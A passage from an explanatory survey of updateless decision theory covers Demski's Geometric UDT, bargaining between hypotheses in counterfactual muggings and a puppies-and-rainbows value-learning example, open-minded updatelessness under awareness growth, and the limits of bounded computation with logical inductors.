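This behaviour, which many people would find sensible in the single-coin repetition, depends on setting the disagreement point at $0, even though an agent that refuses every offer keeps its $500 however the coin lands. If refusing counts as disagreement, the tails side gains −100k, which is never positive, so the two sides agree on no payments. Demski acknowledges that the branch that benefits from the mugging "has nothing to offer" the branch that pays, and he asks the reader to imagine that the payments belong to some larger deal. He calls the analysis hand-wavy and lists a sensible version of bargaining-based UDT among his open problems.

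### Geometric UDT

Demski offered a concrete version in *Geometric UDT*, which he published in November 2025. It has three steps:

1. Divide the prior P into hypotheses Hᵢ, so that P(x) = Σ P(Hᵢ) · P(x | Hᵢ).
2. Take as the disagreement point the policy π_b that an updateful theory would follow. This could be updateful evidential decision theory. It could also be Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, using its current probabilities, and acts as though that hypothesis were true.
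3. Follow the policy π that maximises the product of the gains,

Π [E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, π_b)], taken over all hypotheses Hᵢ.

The updateful disagreement point is meant to ensure that, whichever hypothesis is true, the agent does at least as well on average as an updateful agent would have done. Demski says he chose Nash's rule mostly out of habit and that other bargaining rules might also work.

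He also gives a variant that raises each gain to the power P(Hᵢ), which makes the result depend less on how one divides the prior. Suppose we split a hypothesis with probability p and gain g into two equally likely hypotheses that differ only in some irrelevant detail. The plain product then contains g² instead of g, while the weighted product still contains g^p, because g^(p/2) · g^(p/2) = g^p.

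A commenter worried that if the gains are below 1, the exponents give improbable hypotheses more weight, since 0.01 to the power 0.1 is about 0.63, while 0.01 to the power 0.9 is about 0.016. This seems mistaken, because measuring utility in smaller units multiplies every policy's product by the same number and so can't change which policy has the largest product.

### Puppies and rainbows

*Geometric UDT* uses the example of a superintelligent AI that has to learn what humans value. Its designers have narrowed the possibilities down to puppies and rainbows and consider them equally likely. The AI will know which is right within three seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows. Filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. Making the wrong thing is worth nothing.

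The hypotheses can also be nosy, meaning that a hypothesis's utility depends on what the agent does in worlds where that hypothesis is false. Demski supposes that under nosy puppy values, a puppy made in the rainbow world is worth exactly as much as one made in the puppy world, and that the same is true of rainbows under nosy rainbow values. Each pair in the table gives a policy's value if humans value rainbows, followed by its value if they value puppies.

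| Policy | Ordinary hypotheses | Expected | Nosy hypotheses | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always puppies | 0 and 90 | 45 | 0 and 180 | 90 |
| Always rainbows | 100 and 0 | 50 | 200 and 0 | 100 |
| The opposite of what humans value | 0 and 0 | 0 | 100 and 90 | 95 |
| What humans value | 100 and 90 | 95 | 100 and 90 | 95 |

With ordinary hypotheses, classic UDT makes whatever humans turn out to value. An updateful machine would do the same, so this policy is also the disagreement point, and neither hypothesis can do better.

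But the formula in step 3, read literally, picks the worst policy on the list. Doing the opposite of what humans value changes the two values by −100 and −90, whose product is +9,000, whereas staying at the disagreement point gives zero. A commenter pointed out this flaw in general terms and added that one could easily assume it away. Nash had already avoided it by considering only agreements that leave nobody below the disagreement point. With that restriction, the machine makes what humans value.

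With nosy hypotheses, classic UDT always makes rainbows and ignores what it has learned about people. Giving nosy hypotheses zero probability would avoid this, but Demski declines to, because human values may well be nosy. For example, someone has nosy values if they care about what happens in the Game of Life (a mathematical system of cells that live and die on a grid) in the abstract, not only on particular computers.

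Demski argues that the value of one world can depend on events in another because a world can contain facts about what would have happened elsewhere. Somebody in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world, or mathematics might contain a description of both. Beliefs can also make an ordinary hypothesis behave like a nosy one. If Omega lives in the puppy world, simulates the rainbow world and creates or destroys puppies depending on what it finds, then a machine that cares only about local puppies still has a reason to care about what it would do in the rainbow world. Demski credits Diffractor with discovering the phenomenon.

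Under Geometric UDT, the disagreement point is again to make what humans value, at 100 and 90. Let x be the number of worlds in which the machine makes rainbows, from 0 to 2, averaging over any lots it draws. The two values are then

rainbow hypothesis: 100x;

puppy hypothesis: 90 · (2 − x).

Any increase in one decreases the other, so x = 1 is the only outcome that leaves neither below the disagreement point. The rule therefore keeps the updateful outcome, and the machine doesn't abandon people who love puppies, but the bargaining has added nothing. The rule is also indifferent between making what humans value and making the opposite, because nosy hypotheses, as Demski defines them here, assign the same utility to puppies in either world.

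### Whether always making rainbows is a mistake

A commenter on *Geometric UDT* thought that always making rainbows was the right answer. If neither hypothesis's values depend on which world is real, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. The commenter suspected that the example seems troubling because real people trust some process for working out what they value, rather than being undecided between two fixed answers. On this view, a properly built machine would follow that process.

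Demski replied that even odds could mean two things. If people really do value puppies and rainbows half and half, the machine should make rainbows. If they have one true value but don't know which it is, the machine should ideally maximise that one, and making only rainbows would be a catastrophe for people who love puppies. He compared this to frequentist statistics, which looks for guarantees that hold whatever an unknown quantity turns out to be. In his view, people can know that Geometric UDT is better by their true values without knowing what those values are.

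The figures for nosy hypotheses don't support that last claim. If the true value is rainbows, always making rainbows is worth 200 and Geometric UDT only 100. The claim would hold if people counted only what happens in the real world. Those who love puppies would then gain 90 and those who love rainbows would lose nothing, but the hypotheses would no longer be nosy. Demski reached much the same conclusion in an earlier draft, posted below his reply, where he wrote that the case for tying the machine's values to ours relies on an assumption of non-nosiness.

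Geometric UDT still guarantees that neither hypothesis ends up with nothing. That is a good reason to prefer it if one wants insurance against a disaster, but someone who accepts even odds and maximises expected utility does not need the insurance.

Another commenter suggested an easy fix: the designers could tell the machine to match its output to the values it observes around it, instead of maximising the favoured thing everywhere. This removes nosiness by design. It would probably satisfy most people, but it gives the wrong result if their values extend to other worlds.

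### A case with real gains from trade

The two hypotheses have nothing to trade in Demski's example, but a small change gives them something. Suppose both are nosy, so that each assigns one unit of utility to every unit of its good, whichever world the machine makes it in. Suppose also that each world is better suited to making the other hypothesis's good. In the rainbow world the machine can make 60 rainbows or 100 puppies, and in the puppy world it can make 60 puppies or 100 rainbows.

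| Policy | Value if rainbows are right | Value if puppies are right | Gains over the disagreement point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each world makes its own good | 60 | 60 | 0 and 0 |
| Each world makes the other's good | 100 | 100 | 40 and 40 |
| Always rainbows | 160 | 0 | 100 and −60 |
| Always puppies | 0 | 160 | −60 and 100 |

An updateful machine makes each world's own good in that world and gets 60 under either hypothesis. A machine using geometric UDT makes the other world's good instead, which raises both values to 100.

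At even odds, classic UDT makes the same exchange, since its expected value is 100, while always making one good is worth 80. The two theories differ when one hypothesis is more probable. If rainbows have a prior probability of 0.7, always making rainbows is worth 0.7 × 160 = 112, so UDT makes only rainbows. The unweighted rule keeps the even exchange. The weighted rule favours rainbows but still gives puppies some weight. It has the machine draw lots at the start, with an 8 per cent chance of making only rainbows and a 92 per cent chance of making the exchange. That is worth 104.8 if rainbows are right and 92 if puppies are, compared with 100 in either case under the even exchange.

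### Hypotheses with nothing to gain

The rule fails if two hypotheses have exactly opposite utilities. A deal that helps all the others but doesn't affect this pair gives each of the two a gain of zero, so the whole product is zero and the rule ranks the deal no higher than the disagreement point. Demski raises this problem in *Geometric UDT* and told a commenter that a single such pair is enough to cause it, unless he had made an error. In his example, the nosy puppy and rainbow hypotheses are such a pair, apart from a difference of scale, so they could block agreements about unrelated matters.

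If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, any policy that improves matters for one makes them worse for another. Demski expects this to be common when machine learning generates the hypotheses. He suggests the policy might then need the consent of only a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes actual human values.

A hypothesis can cause this problem even without an opposite. If the updateful policy is already the best one under some hypothesis, the gain under that hypothesis is at most zero, and so is the product. Broad priors contain many such hypotheses, including any world without predictors in which updateful choice works perfectly well. Nash avoided the problem by considering only cases in which both people can gain.

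One repair is to forbid losses to any hypothesis but multiply only the gains of hypotheses that can gain. An exactly opposed pair then drops out of the product. A nearly opposed pair stays in and still has a lot of influence. This is because Nash's rule doesn't depend on the scale of utilities, so doubling a tiny gain counts as much as doubling an enormous one.

### The prior that a bargain implies

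Demski argues that an agent following Geometric UDT still maximises expected utility under some prior. He relies on the complete class theorem. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Pareto Optimal Models*, state it for statistics: if no other model has less risk in one state of nature without having more in another, then the model must minimise average risk under some prior over those states. Demski had set out a proof for finite problems in *Complete Class* (2018). For policies it runs as follows:

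1. List what each policy is worth under each hypothesis, and treat the list as a point in space.
2. The agent can draw lots between policies at the start, so every point on a line between two available points is also available. The available points therefore form a convex set.
3. Take a policy that nobody can improve for one hypothesis without a loss to another. No available point lies in the region of improvements on it.
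4. A flat surface can separate two convex sets that don't overlap. The direction at right angles to that surface gives each hypothesis a weight. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are a prior under which the policy is optimal.

The agent's ability to draw lots is essential. Suppose three policies are worth (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1) in two possible worlds. Neither (1, 10) nor (10, 1) beats (2, 2) in both worlds, so (2, 2) is Pareto optimal, yet no prior makes it the best choice. If the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between (1, 10) and (10, 1), it gets an average of 5.5 in each world, so (2, 2) is no longer Pareto optimal.

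Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove a similar result for parties who disagree about the facts as well as what they want. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice, who is 90 per cent sure that the cake is red, and Bob, who is 90 per cent sure that it is green. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Equal shares give them 20 each. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

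A robot could not follow this policy if it kept fixed weights on their utilities and updated each person's expectations on the colour. It has to shift its priorities towards whoever predicted better, much as in Bayesian updating. A bargain between hypotheses can therefore include learning, because each side is willing to lose influence in cases it considers unlikely. Critch and Russell use a standard model of sequential decisions without cross-branch entanglement, but their derivation of the weights requires only the drawing of lots.

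For Nash's rule the weights have a simple form. Let gᵢ be the gain of hypothesis i at the best policy, and suppose that all the gains are positive. If a small change of policy could raise Σ (change in gᵢ) / gᵢ, it would raise the product too, so the best policy must maximise the sum of expected utilities with weights proportional to

1/gᵢ, or P(Hᵢ)/gᵢ in the probability-weighted version.

A hypothesis with a large gain thus gets a small weight. In the game with five offers and lots, the agent's expected final wealth is $25,250 after heads and $252.50 after tails. The weights on heads and tails are in the ratio 1 to 100, so the agent acts as though heads had a probability of 1/101. Demski calls such a prior "fair" and contrasts it with the agent's "honest" prior, which gives heads a probability of 1/2.

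An agent can't calculate the fair prior and then run ordinary UDT without the bargaining, because policies would tie and UDT would leave the choice to a tie-breaking rule. At a prior of 1/101, the expected gain from a payment exactly equals the expected cost, so a UDT agent has no preference between accepting all five offers and accepting none. The same problem arises with the nosy puppies and rainbows. The only prior that supports the outcome of 100 and 90 gives rainbows a probability of 9/19, and under it all four policies are worth about 94.7.

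The existence of such a prior is also little reason to favour the bargain, since always making rainbows is optimal under some prior too. *Complete Class* makes the same point about groups of people, where the theorem shows that some weights exist but not whether they are fair. Here, Nash's rule and the disagreement point together make a prior fair.

The weights also depend on the available policies and what they are worth, so a new decision problem can change the prior. A commenter on *Geometric UDT* asked whether the correct prior would then depend on one's values. Demski said it would, because probabilities in UDT feel more like a "caring measure", which expresses how much the agent cares about what happens in each branch. This position is coherent, but it gives up the idea that a prior is what the agent believed before it considered the problem.

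### What happens in the muggings

In the counterfactual mugging, an updateful agent refuses to pay, so the disagreement point is $0 after either heads or tails. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, a policy of paying gives them gains of $10,000 and −$100. The tails hypothesis can never gain, so the rule doesn't allow payment, even if the offer is repeated on the same coin. If the agent has a single hypothesis, that an honest Omega will toss a fair coin, there is only one gain to consider, and the agent pays as classic UDT would.

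With a fresh coin every week, almost everyone who pays comes out ahead, but the restriction can still prevent a bargain to always pay. If each possible sequence of 100 flips is a separate hypothesis, always paying leaves only the all-tails sequence worse off. That is enough to rule the policy out, because the restriction forbids a loss to any hypothesis, however improbable. The exponents in the weighted version don't help for the same reason.

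A more cautious policy, such as waiting for a head before paying, fails too. For any policy that ever pays, some sequence of flips leads to the first week in which it would pay and lands tails from then on. In that sequence the agent pays at least once and never collects, because it wasn't prepared to pay in any earlier week. Every such policy therefore loses money in some sequence, so the only policy that satisfies the rule is never to pay.

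| Problem | The whole game as one hypothesis | Each result of the coin or coins as its own hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Single mugging | Pays | Refuses |
| One coin, offered every week | Always pays | Never pays |
| Fresh coin every week | Always pays | Never pays |
| Symmetric mugging | Pays | Pays |

The symmetric mugging is the exception because both sides gain from paying, so they agree however one divides the prior.

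Partitions between these extremes give other results. Suppose there are 100 fresh coins and only two hypotheses, one for each result of the first flip. Paying in every week but the first is worth $490,050 to each hypothesis. Paying in the first week as well changes this to $500,050 for heads and $489,950 for tails, which raises the product of the two values. The tails hypothesis loses $100 on the first week but still gets almost half a million dollars from the whole deal. Demski could only imagine this kind of larger bargain in 2024. The bargain works because each hypothesis averages over the other 99 coins.

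So the same agent, with the same probabilities and utilities, may always pay or never pay, depending on how we group the possibilities into hypotheses. The exponents correct for splitting a hypothesis into duplicates, but not for splitting it into one where the agent gains from a policy and one where it loses.

Demski is concerned with uncertainty about which prior is correct, which suggests that each hypothesis in the partition should be a candidate prior. Each prior would assign probabilities to ordinary chance events such as coin tosses, so their outcomes would not be separate hypotheses.

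Suppose that under one hypothesis Omega is honest, and under another it is a swindler who takes the money and never pays anyone. The swindler hypothesis blocks any payment made before the agent has evidence about Omega. But it allows a policy of paying once the agent has seen Omega give $10,000 to someone else, since under that hypothesis this never happens. If we multiply only the gains of hypotheses under which the agent can gain, the agent adopts this policy. It learns what kind of predictor it faces and stays updateless about the coin, which is close to what Demski wanted from a learning agent.

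This partition still leaves difficulties. In the single-coin repetition, an agent convinced that Omega is honest will pay forever, because the coin is inside the honest hypothesis. Lizard World also has more power than under classic UDT. Its lizards reward updateful behaviour, so they already have all they want at the disagreement point and can block every payment on Earth, however improbable they are.

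It is also not always clear what counts as an ordinary chance event. If an unknown digit of pi counts as one, like a coin flip, it belongs inside a hypothesis, and the agent pays as long as Omega keeps asking. If the digit's two possible values belong to different candidate priors, the agent never pays. Demski asked in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* what distinguishes the uncertainties an agent should update on from those it should not. Without an answer, Geometric UDT does not determine whether the agent should pay in either the coin or the digit case.

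## Revising the prior when new possibilities come to mind

In the models so far, the agent can list all its hypotheses before the game begins. Real agents sometimes discover a possibility they had never considered, which philosophers call awareness growth. A card player who is unsure whether an opponent holds an ace can give that a probability and plan for it, but a player who has never heard of one of the rules can't plan for it and may discover it halfway through the game.

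UDT has trouble when the prior leaves something out, because the policy stays in force even after the agent finds out what it missed. Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin discuss this problem in a 2023 essay, *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which shares its title with the LessWrong reference page quoted earlier. They worry that early AI systems, racing to commit before their rivals do, might adopt policies before they have thought of many possibilities.

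Ordinary updating doesn't help because, as a commenter under *Open-Minded Updatelessness* explained, an agent that is certain that X or Y is true stays certain of it however much it updates. A new possibility Z that excludes both can therefore only get probability zero.

### Chicken against a predictor

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare (drive straight on) or swerve. Alice's opponent is a predictor who works out how she will respond, then moves first, in full view of her. If both dare, they crash and Alice gets −10. She gets −1 if he dares and she swerves, and 0 if he swerves and she dares.

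A normal predictor does whatever is best for him given Alice's policy. He dares if she would swerve in response, and swerves if she would dare. A policy of always daring is therefore worth 0 to Alice, and a policy of swerving when he dares is worth −1. Once he has dared, swerving is better for her, but a normal predictor never dares if her policy is to dare.

Suppose there are also "crazy" predictors, who dare whatever Alice's policy is. They needn't be irrational. One might simply like crashing, or have made a commitment on the basis of some idea of fairness that Alice has never come across. If p is the prior probability that the predictor is crazy, the two policies are worth

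always dare: (1 − p) × 0 + p × (−10) = −10p;

swerve if he dares: −1.

Alice should swerve if p exceeds 1/10. At p = 0.05, always daring is worth −0.5, so Alice adopts that policy if she is a UDT agent. If the predictor then dares, she knows he must be crazy but crashes into him anyway. An updateful agent would swerve at any value of p, so normal predictors would always dare against her.

### The same game with a gap in the prior

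Now suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors, so they don't appear in her prior at all, even with a low probability. Always daring seems to be worth 0, so she adopts that policy. Then the predictor dares, which she had thought impossible. The essay assumes this brings the crazy type to mind, though she might equally suspect that she had misperceived the move.

If Alice is closed-mindedly updateless, she ignores the discovery and keeps to her policy. She is consistent over time, but she gets −10 against every crazy predictor because of an oversight. Her policy may also become impossible to follow, if she discovers a rule that forbids the action she had planned. The authors suggest that she could then become open-minded, or follow the permitted policy closest to the original.

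If Alice is open-mindedly updateless, she makes a new prior that covers everything she is now aware of. It consists of the probabilities that, as she now sees things, she should have assigned before the game began. The essay calls this moment time 0. The ex-ante optimal version of open-mindedness requires two things whenever the agent's awareness grows:

- The agent replaces its prior in this way.
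- From then on, it follows the policy that is best under the new prior, choosing only among policies that agree with what it has already done.

Suppose Alice follows the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to each type she can think of. She then decides that p should have been 1/2. Always daring would be worth −5, so she swerves. If she had concluded that p should have been 0.05, she would have dared, just as if she were closed-minded. The new prior includes the possibility that the dare revealed, but she stays updateless by not updating it on the dare itself.

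A commenter saw a precedent in the philosopher Chris Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences*, in which agents estimate their initial probabilities and carry out the plan that was best under those probabilities.

### What a rigorous version would need

These definitions are informal, but the authors say that the "generalised extensive-form games" of Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2013) could make them exact. An ordinary extensive-form game is a single tree of possible moves. A generalised one has several trees, and which of them an agent has in mind depends on what it is aware of.

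Alice's game needs two trees, one with only the normal predictor and one with both types. A history then records her awareness as well as what she has seen:

- h₁: he swerves, and she is aware only of the normal type.
- h₂: he dares, and she is aware only of the normal type.
- h₃: he dares, and she is aware of both types.

A policy specifies an action for each of the three histories. "Dare, dare, swerve" is the open-minded policy at p = 1/2, and "dare, dare, dare" is the closed-minded one. Alice planned for h₂ at the start but never reaches it, because a dare always takes her to h₃. An ordinary policy has no entry for h₃. This notation adds one, so we can state exactly which policies are still available at each history and compare their expected utilities under p_h, the prior that the agent holds at history h, which the framework takes as given.

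### A predictor who gains by making Alice aware

Open-mindedness can put Alice at a disadvantage. If she would swerve on becoming aware of crazy predictors, a normal predictor can foresee this and dare. She then thinks of the crazy type and swerves.

| Alice's policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average at p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Swerve once aware of the crazy type | −1 | −1 | −1 |

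*Open-Minded Updatelessness* calls an agent exploitable if some adversary does best by increasing the agent's awareness, and if the policies the agent then considers best do worse against that adversary than the ones it considered best before. This comparison uses the agent's new beliefs. Alice is exploitable in this sense, since she gets −1 from the normal predictor instead of 0.

Under the unexploitable version of open-mindedness, the agent revises its policy as before unless doing so would make it exploitable. In that case, it keeps to the policies it found acceptable before its awareness grew. It can still take account of a newly discovered rule if no opponent stands to gain. In Chicken, however, it always dares, which is worth −5 under the prior it now accepts. When p exceeds 1/10, no policy is both ex-ante optimal and unexploitable.

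The authors prefer ex-ante optimality. If Alice accepts her new prior, she must also accept that the best policy under it sometimes loses to a normal predictor. The loss is like an insurance premium, because she gives up 1 against normal predictors to save 9 against crazy ones. They add in the comments that she would have chosen the same policy if she had known about both types from the start, and that normal predictors would have exploited it then too.

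One commenter objected that in Chicken, any way of revoking a commitment loses value. That is true if every opponent is normal, but then the example has no crazy type to discover. Another commenter worried that rivals would act crazily on purpose to get craziness into each other's priors, restarting the race to commit first. An author replied that open-mindedness only gives others a reason to tell an agent things it would have wanted to know at the start.

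This reply holds only if each discovery takes the agent closer to the policy it would choose with full awareness. Suppose there is a third type, a bully, who does damage worth −20 to anyone who would swerve when he dares and leaves everyone else alone. If Alice were aware of all three types and considered them equally likely, always daring would be worth −10/3 and swerving −22/3. She would dare, as she would have done when she knew only of normal predictors. But if a normal predictor's dare makes her think of the crazy type and not of the bully, she swerves. An opponent who controls which possibilities she discovers can thus lead her to a policy that she would reject both before the discovery and with full awareness. Ignoring every discovery would still be a poor defence, because some will be important.

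### Where the new prior comes from

The model takes as input a rule that sets the prior for each state of awareness. In Chicken, this rule determines Alice's choice, because she dares if p is below 1/10 and swerves if it is above. Epistemologists largely agree on how to respond to new evidence, but Pettigrew observes in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* that they have no satisfactory account of how to respond to new possibilities.

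The best-known proposal is reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø introduced in 2013. It keeps the ratios between old probabilities fixed. If P is the agent's probability function before its awareness grows and P⁺ is the one afterwards, then

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

for any A and B that the agent was already aware of. Suppose somebody gives cold, rainy weather a probability of 0.4 and cold, snowy weather 0.1. They then realise that it could be misty instead and give that 0.2. The older probabilities shrink by a fifth, to 0.32 and 0.08, so rain remains four times as likely as snow.

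Alice knew of only one type of predictor, so she has no ratio between types to preserve, and any value of p satisfies this rule. In *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) note more generally that Karni and Vierø's model doesn't fully determine the revised probabilities, and they propose a further assumption to narrow them down.

Where reverse Bayesianism does give an answer, it can be the wrong one. *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) gives two examples. In the first, you are staying at a flat that Bob rents and shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so you also give probability 1/2 to the singer being a tenant. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. Under reverse Bayesianism,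 "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" must stay equally probable, which leaves no probability for the other tenant singing. It would be more sensible to lower the probabilities for Bob and the landlord equally, perhaps to 1/3 each.

In the second example, someone is about to toss a fair coin. You believe the tails side always shows a lion, so heads and lion each have probability 1/2. You then realise that some coins show Stonehenge instead. This example has the same formal structure as the first, with heads corresponding to the landlord, the lion to Bob and Stonehenge to the other tenant. But here heads should stay at 1/2, and only the lion should become less probable.

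Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on reverse Bayesianism could give the right result in both cases. She tests one under which the ratio of A's probability to B's stays fixed only if the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison between them. This gives the right result for the singer, but for the coin it requires the probability of heads to fall along with that of the lion, say to 0.4 each.

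An updateless agent could lose money through such a mistake. Suppose Omega offers a counterfactual mugging on this coin, with a prize of $120 instead of $10,000. If heads has probability 1/2, paying is worth 0.5 × 120 − 0.5 × 100 = $10. But if the agent has lowered the probability of heads to 0.4 because it learned about the engraving, it will value paying at 0.4 × 120 − 0.6 × 100 = −$12 and refuse a good offer.

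Mahtani's explanation is that people often have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. A first-time visitor to the flat would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, but an old friend of Bob's would be astonished. Two people can therefore start with the same explicit probabilities and have good reason to revise them differently. This would help open-minded updatelessness, because Alice's answer to her question about time 0 could then be right or wrong. The prior she should have had could depend on how surprised she would have been to meet a crazy predictor. Mahtani doesn't claim that this explanation covers radically new concepts, which are probably the harder cases for an agent that starts out knowing very little.

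The restriction came from Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, which objects to reverse Bayesianism on the grounds that a new possibility can itself be evidence about old ones. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after saying she had to work late, and conclude that they are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. This possibility, which you had never thought of, makes an affair less likely relative to their simply being good friends.

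A defender of the rule could divide this into two steps, where the ratios stay fixed when the new possibility first appears and change afterwards. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the second step would be strange, because nothing would prompt the learning. They accept that the rule may hold in narrower settings, such as a choice between mutually exclusive scientific theories, but deny that there is any general rule for changing one's beliefs as little as possible when awareness grows.

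Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues that Mahtani's cases show we can't state a rule for probabilities until we have an account of how awareness itself changes. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends orthodox Bayesianism and holds that an agent whose awareness grows is learning to make finer distinctions among possibilities it already had. Even if this view is right, Alice must still decide how to divide "the predictor" into normal and crazy ones.

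A commenter on the essay thought that researchers should first solve the problem of setting priors, because too much depends on it. Setting priors is even harder for mathematical facts. Suppose Omega offers a mugging based on a digit of pi that the agent has never thought about, and at the same time proves that the digit is unfavourable. An open-minded agent would have to ask what probability it should have given the digit before it saw the proof. The essay acknowledges this difficulty, but points out that every theory that uses priors over mathematical facts has it.

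### When an agent would choose to become closed-minded

An open-minded agent might prefer to commit to a fixed policy and ignore later discoveries. *Open-Minded Updatelessness* names three possible reasons, at least one of which must hold:

- Staying open-minded takes more computation.
- The agent expects that it would come to hold beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse.
- Others respond differently to a closed-minded agent, perhaps because a fixed policy is easier to simulate and so makes a more effective commitment.

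The second reason can apply in Chicken. Suppose Alice gives probability 0.05 to the catch-all hypothesis that some kind of opponent she hasn't thought of will dare whatever she does. She knows that once she can describe that opponent, she will apply the principle of indifference and raise its probability to 1/2. She would then swerve, and a normal predictor would dare because he foresees this. By her present beliefs, staying open-minded is worth −1, while committing to always dare is worth −10 × 0.05 = −0.5. She should be willing to give up as much as 0.5 for a device that prevents her from changing her mind.

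This problem disappears if the probability of a new hypothesis must be taken from the catch-all. The philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed such a scheme as part of their "open-minded Bayesianism", the source of the essay's term. Alice could then give the crazy type at most 0.05, so she would still dare after the discovery and wouldn't need the device.

But Wenmackers and Romeijn represent the catch-all's probability by a symbol with no definite value. Sterkenburg and de Heide (*On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, 2021) point out that there may then be no fact about whether this probability is below a given number, and so no clear limit on how much of it the agent can take. The catch-all can constrain Alice only if its probability is an actual number, and it isn't obvious how anyone should choose a probability for everything they have failed to think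 of.

The essay leaves the general question for later work because answering it requires a model of what an agent believes about its own future awareness. It therefore doesn't establish whether open-minded agents tile (would choose successors that decide as they do).

### Repeated play

If Alice meets the same predictor many times, she has more options. Suppose they play 100 rounds, the predictor's payoffs mirror hers, and he foresees her whole policy. Suppose she would set p at 0.3 when she became aware of the crazy type. In a single round she would swerve, and a normal predictor would exploit her. Over 100 rounds she can dare the first 11 times he dares, and swerve after that.

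| Alice's policy once aware | Total against a normal predictor | Total against a crazy predictor | Average at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −1,000 | −300 |
| Always swerve when he dares | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Dare the first 11 times he dares, then swerve | 0 | −199 | −59.7 |

A normal predictor could eventually make Alice give in by daring every time, but he would lose 110 from the 11 crashes and only 100 from swerving in every round. He therefore swerves throughout, and Alice never has to think about crazy predictors. Alice's policy is better than swerving at once for any p up to about 1/2. An open-minded agent is therefore much harder to exploit in a long game than in a single round, provided its opponent also cares about the later rounds.

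Open-mindedness makes less difference in the single-coin repetition. Suppose the agent has been paying for months when it first occurs to it that Omega may be a swindler who never pays anyone. If it decides that it should have given this a prior probability of s, each further payment is worth

(1 − s) × 4,950 − s × 100 = 4,950 − 5,050s

dollars before discounting. The agent goes on paying unless s is above about 0.98. Open-mindedness therefore doesn't provide what Eventual Learning was meant to secure, since an agent that has already thought of everything relevant simply follows classic UDT.

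Revising the prior can make Lizard World more of a problem. Suppose an agent has paid Omega for years, with a fresh coin each week, and then thinks of lizards who reward people for refusing. It decides that the lizards should have had a prior probability of 0.001. If they offer a single reward for a perfect record of refusals, the agent keeps paying, because every policy still available to it includes its past payments and so can't earn the reward. But if they offer $5 million for each week's refusal, the agent stops paying, because under the new prior refusing is worth $5,000 a week and paying is worth about $4,945.

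New hypotheses can also keep arriving forever. An ordinary Bayesian whose prior includes the true hypothesis among finitely many will almost certainly come to predict as well as that hypothesis does. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that Wenmackers and Romeijn's agents lose this guarantee, even if the true hypothesis is already on their list, because they may keep adding false hypotheses that fit the past too closely.

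For example, suppose that before each toss of a fair coin, somebody proposes a new hypothesis that matches every past toss, predicts heads next, and treats all later tosses as fair. An agent that always gives the newest hypothesis a probability of 1/2 will forecast heads at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75 per cent every time. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin lands heads, and lose an average of 10 cents on each toss for as long as the game lasts.

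Sterkenburg and de Heide restore a version of the guarantee with two changes. They take each new hypothesis's prior from a limited catch-all, and they give the hypothesis no credit for fitting data that came in before anyone proposed it.

The instruction to return to time 0 can have much the same effect if the agent follows it honestly. Before any tosses, there were 2²⁰ (about a million) equally good hypotheses of this kind about the first 20 tosses, so the one that later fit should have received only about a millionth of their joint prior. Its perfect fit only cancels that factor, leaving it with roughly the weight that the whole group had at the start. Since the priors of all such groups must add up to no more than 1, later groups contribute less and less. However, the agent has to assign these priors as if it had not seen the tosses, when it has already seen them all.

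## Updateless choice with limited computation

The proposals so far assume that an agent can find the policy its theory recommends. UDT1.1 as written does this by comparing every policy, which is infeasible even in small problems. Suppose that at each of ten steps, the agent sees one of two possible observations and then takes one of two actions. A deterministic policy picks an action for each history, meaning the string of observations so far. There are 2 histories after one step, 4 after two and 1,024 after ten, or 2,046 in all, so there are 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies, a number with 616 digits. An eleventh step would more than square that number.

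In ordinary problems, the agent can take a shortcut by working backwards from the last step and choosing the best action in each history separately, which takes about 2,046 comparisons. This works because what the agent would do in one history doesn't affect the others. The shortcut doesn't work when there are predictors. For any policy, one can describe a world that rewards only agents with exactly that policy, so an agent that assumes nothing about its world has to check every policy.

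Describing a decision problem takes an enormous amount of data when the chance of each observation may depend on the whole policy. *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024) points out that classic UDT puts all this data into the prior without explaining where it came from.

### Logical inductors

An agent with limited computing power is also uncertain about mathematics, including the results of its own unfinished calculations. Logical inductors, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced in 2016, assign probabilities to mathematical statements. They work like a betting market in which each statement has a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the ticket's price is the statement's probability. Every day a theorem prover announces new results, and simple programs called traders buy and sell tickets. The inductor sets prices so that no trader with a reasonable running time can make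 unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose the inductor priced "this digit is a 7" at 20 cents for every digit of pi too remote to compute. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader that always sold at that price would gain an average of 10 cents per sale, forever. To prevent this, the inductor has to lower the price to about 10 cents. For similar reasons, its prices for statements about its own later prices are also reasonable.

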